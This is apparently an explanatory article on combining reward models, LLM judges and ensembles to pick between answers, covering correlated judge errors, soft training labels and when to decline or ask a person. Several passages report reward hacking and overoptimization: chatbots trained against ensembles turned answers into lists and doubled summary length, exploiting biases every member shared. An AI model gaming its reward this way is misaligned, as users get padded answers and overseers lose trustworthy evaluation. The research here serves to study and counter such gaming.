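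Treating the reward model's score gap as a measure of its confidence can improve accuracy without a third model. Suppose the reward model is right on 90% of pairs with a large gap and 50% of an equal number with a small gap, for an average of 70%. The log-odds that it is right are then 2.197 for large gaps and 0 for small ones. Following the reward model on large gaps and a judge that is right 80% of the time on small ones gives 85% accuracy, and the judge has to read only half the pairs.

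A judge's confidence helps predict whether it will agree with people. *ReFigBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models rebuild scientific figures as PowerPoint slides, compares a judge's scores with people's choices. The judge matched 72.4% of clear human preferences overall, about half when its two scores were less than two points apart, and 87.0% when they were more than ten points apart. However, some of a judge's uncertainty reflects disagreement among people. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026), two authors labelled the same 204 comparisons. They agreed on 55% of the pairs where the judge was least certain and 82% of those where it was most certain.

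In practice, a developer can fit the weights on labelled mixed pairs by logistic regression:

log-odds that A is right = w₁ × score gap + w₂ × judge's log-odds + w₃ × length difference

Leaving out a constant term ensures that swapping the answers only flips the sign. If the two models often make the same mistakes, the regression gives them less weight than simple addition would. The length term can correct for a bias that both models share.

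### When both models prefer longer answers

In this example, both models favour longer answers, but their average accuracies are still 70% and 80%. The correct answer is longer in half the mixed pairs, and each model is right on 95% of those. In the other half, the reward model is right 45% of the time and the judge 65%. Within each half, their mistakes are independent.

| Outcome | Share of mixed pairs | Shared choice is right |
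|---|---|---|
| Both pick the longer answer | 55% | 82% |
| Both pick the shorter answer | 15% | 99% |
| Either kind of agreement | 70% | 86% |

The models now agree more often, but when they agree they are right 86% of the time instead of 90%. When the correct answer is the shorter one, they are right in only 60% of the cases where they agree. A system that accounts for the bias by keeping the shorter answer whenever the models disagree has an overall accuracy of 85.5%, compared with 80% for the judge alone.

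Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often real judges err together. They convert the average correlation ρ between the errors of n judges into an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten judges built from five small open models had an average correlation of 0.21, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three frontier judges from different companies (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were each 91 to 93% accurate on pairs from RewardBench 2, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. At that correlation, when two judges that are each right 92% of the time agree, their verdict is right about 95% of the time, compared with 99% if their errors were independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an even lower ratio of effective to actual judges. All nine judges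 were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would produce less than one such item.

Using judges from different companies didn't help much. Errors had a correlation of 0.42 between frontier judges from different providers, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's own. The correlation was only 0.07 between a frontier judge and a small open one, but small judges also make more mistakes. On RewardBench 2, the three frontier judges reached 93.3% by majority vote, while a mixed panel of eleven reached 91.5%. The mixed panel did better on a set of safety questions, 71.3% to 68.0%.

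A low correlation between votes doesn't prove that the majority is reliable either. Hossain and colleagues reversed the labels on up to 20% of pairs, choosing pairs where judges with a strong position bias already favoured the answer that the new label marked as wrong. The majority became less reliable, yet the correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, and the apparent number of independent judges rose from 3.4 to 6.0. So a developer needs labelled examples as well as the votes to tell how reliable the majority is.

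### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same answers. The system can rank answers by the mean of the scores, by the lowest score, or by the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. Here are two made-up answers, with the variance of the scores as the measure of disagreement:

| Answer | Three models' scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
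| A | 3.0, 2.8, −0.4 | 1.80 | −0.40 | 0.59 |
| B | 1.4, 1.2, 1.0 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 1.19 |

The mean picks A, while the two cautious rules pick B because one model dislikes A.

In an early study, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five small reward models on the same data with different random seeds and used them to choose from pools of up to 12,500 answers. A larger reward model stood in for human judges. Ensembles improved the final result by about 30% over an average single model, and by about 75% when they flipped a quarter of the training labels to imitate human disagreement. With flipped labels, choosing by the mean still overoptimized in the largest pools, while the cautious rules did not.

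Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference data and were less optimistic. Taking the minimum score did worse overall than the other rules, and taking the mean was usually best or close to it. The choice of rule mattered less than whether the ensemble's members shared their pretraining (the first, general stage of training on text). For summaries of Reddit posts, best-of-n beat an ordinary answer 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with five that shared their pretraining, and 90% with five pretrained separately. A larger reward model judged these comparisons, so all three figures may be too high.

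Even the separately pretrained models shared some errors. When the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a chatbot against an ensemble, about half its answers became lists, compared with about 8% of answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so there was no disagreement to penalise.

Later work explains why adding more models can't fix this. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble with a shared bias grows, it converges on the biased preference. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that a shared error can't be detected from the scores alone. If every model overrates an answer by two points, the scores are the same as if the answer were two points better.

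Afrin and Shihab also compared six ways of using five reward models to choose among 32 answers to school maths problems. None was clearly better than the plain mean. Averaging all five raised the share of problems solved by 2.8 percentage points compared with using one, with a 95% interval of 0.3 to 5.8. The generator was tiny and solved only 3% of problems per attempt, so these results are weak evidence about stronger systems, but they give no reason to prefer a complicated rule.

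All these experiments used large pools. For two candidates, a rough calculation gives the likely benefit. If J models' gaps have equally large errors with correlation ρ, averaging multiplies the error variance by

1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J

If models each rank 70% of mixed pairs correctly, with errors that follow a bell curve, combining five independent models would give 88% accuracy. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, five models would give 75%, and adding more could not raise accuracy above 77%.

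### Disagreement that comes from arbitrary constants

The cautious rules have a further problem with pairwise-trained models, whose scores include an unknown constant for each prompt. Suppose the third model in the example had added 5 to both its scores. Its preference between A and B would be exactly the same, but the results would be:

| Answer | Three models' scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
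|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0, 2.8, 4.6 | 3.47 | 2.80 | 3.14 |
| B | 1.4, 1.2, 6.0 | 2.87 | 1.20 | 0.41 |

Both cautious rules now pick A. The choice by mean score is unaffected, because A's lead is still 0.6. Eisenstein and colleagues handled the constants during training by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls every model's scores towards a common zero.

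With two candidates, comparing score gaps is simpler. A's lead over B is 1.6, 1.6 and −1.4 in the three models, with or without the extra 5. The models really do disagree, since two score A higher and one scores B higher.

Disagreement about the gap between the two scores counts equally against choosing A and choosing B, so it can't favour either answer and is only a reason to seek more evidence. A penalty applied to each answer's score separately, by contrast, can change which answer wins.

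### Softer labels for training

When the chosen answer becomes training data, the system can keep its doubts in the label. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, do this for a language model that trains on its own preferences. In each round, the model writes five answers to a prompt and scores each by how much more likely it has become since the start of this training. The previous round's model ranks the same answers. Kendall's τ measures how similar the two rankings are:

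τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

Five answers form ten pairs. If the models order eight of them the same way, τ is 0.6. The consistency C = (τ + 1)/2 is then 0.8, the share of pairs on which they agree. Training uses the top and bottom answers with the loss

C × loss(top answer chosen) + (1 − C) × loss(bottom answer chosen)

This loss is lowest when the model predicts an 80% preference for the top answer. An ordinary label would keep pushing the prediction towards 100%.

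Average accuracy on five question-answering tests, in percent, was:

| Model | Before self-training | Two rounds, ordinary labels | Two rounds, CREAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 80.2 | 80.7 | 83.4 |
| Llama 2 | 49.4 | 40.1 | 50.5 |

For Llama 2, the main benefit was avoiding a collapse. However, consistent rankings can still be wrong. By the last round, successive Llama 3 models agreed on 92% of pairs but ranked answers with at most about 70% accuracy. CREAM also averages C over all prompts in a round, so a clear preference gets the same soft label as a near-tie.

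A developer with a reward model and a judge could instead soften each label separately. In the independent example, the label would be 90% when the models agree and 63% when they don't. The developer could also drop doubtful pairs. Lou and colleagues kept only the half of their training pairs with the lowest uncertainty, and the resulting chatbot did much better than one trained on all the pairs.

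### What to do when the signals conflict

The decision to return an answer depends on the chance that it is correct across all pairs, not only mixed ones. Return to the independent models, which are right on 70% and 80% of mixed pairs, and suppose each picks at random when both answers are right or both are wrong. The judge's choice is then correct this often:

| Generator's success rate | The models agree | The models disagree |
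|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 56% |
| 0.9 | 97% | 94% |

The difficulty of the prompt matters far more than whether the models agree.

Let q be the chance that the answer is correct. Returning it has an expected cost of (1 − q) times the cost of an error, so the system should return it when

q > 1 − (cost of the best alternative / cost of an error)

In a simple case from *TIAR* (2026), which trains models to decline questions, a right answer scores +1, declining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −1. With these payoffs, a model should answer when q is above 50%.

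For a fuller example, let an error cost 10 units. Asking a person costs 3, including the wait, and always produces a correct answer. Returning neither costs 4, because the user has to look elsewhere. With a generator success rate of 0.5, the expected costs are:

| Option | The models agree | The models disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Return the judge's choice | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| Keep the first answer regardless | 5.0 | 5.0 |
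| Ask a person | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Return neither | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Draw a new pair, then return it or ask a person | 2.9 + cost of drawing | 2.9 + cost of drawing |

Unless drawing new answers carries almost no penalty, the system should return the answer the models agree on and ask a person when they disagree. If a long wait raised the penalty for asking to 5, the system should return neither answer when the models disagree.

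Keeping the first answer is the worst option here because two independent samples are equally good on average. But it makes sense when the first answer is a trusted default and the second an untested revision, or when the reward model is too weak to be worth using, which is common. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) tested 14 scorers, including one that simply measures length, on five sets of questions with 32 answers each. In 30 of the 70 combinations, choosing by score did worse than always returning the answer in one fixed position. The comparison is slightly unfair to the scorers because the researchers picked the best position in hindsight. But with about 500 questions per set, luck should improve that position's result by no more than about five points, so any gains from choosing by score in those 30 cases were probably small.

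Drawing again is most useful when both answers look bad, but each new draw is another chance to approve a wrong answer. Allowing only one extra draw avoids most of this risk.

Repeatedly asking the judge about two nearly equal answers is usually wasteful. *Bayesian Fixed-Confidence Best-Arm Identification with Abstention* (2026) studies how to find the best of several options from noisy measurements. Near-ties can use up most of the measurements, and in simulations, allowing the method to decline to choose in a small share of cases greatly reduced the total number of measurements. When both answers are good, the equivalent of declining is to return either one.

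If the dispute is a matter of taste, the system can show the user both answers.

### Evidence on declining to choose

When a system can decline to choose, its coverage is the share of pairs for which it makes a choice, and its selective risk is its error rate on those pairs. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) proves that, for a required coverage, the lowest selective risk comes from declining on the pairs whose chance of error is above a threshold. The hard part of applying this rule is estimating each pair's chance of error.

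*SCOPE* (2026) uses labelled pairs to set an uncertainty threshold above which the judge gives no verdict. The threshold is chosen to keep the expected share of wrong verdicts, among those the judge gives, below a limit such as 5%. The guarantee requires new pairs to resemble the labelled ones, so a new generator needs a new threshold. The guarantee also covers only which answer people prefer, not whether both are wrong.

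The system needs a signal about the answers themselves to decline when both are wrong. Rho and Lee trained a reward model that provides such a signal and has an option to reject both answers. Its zero point is the standard annotators apply to each prompt, and they may accept a rougher answer to a hard request than to an easy one. A developer who needs the same standard for every prompt would have to set it separately.

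*Knowing When to Quit*, a 2026 paper on stopping a language model partway through its reasoning, measures how well a system picks the cases to decline by the share of declined answers that would have been wrong. For both models and both datasets tested, this share was above the overall error rate at every rate of declining, so the method picked out weaker answers better than declining at random would.

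A system can easily pass that test while withholding many correct answers. In the example with a success rate of 0.5, returning an answer only when both models choose the same one lowers the error rate from 35% to 28%. Of the withheld answers, 44% would have been wrong, which is above the overall 35%. But the system declines on 44% of prompts, and more than half of the answers it withholds are correct.
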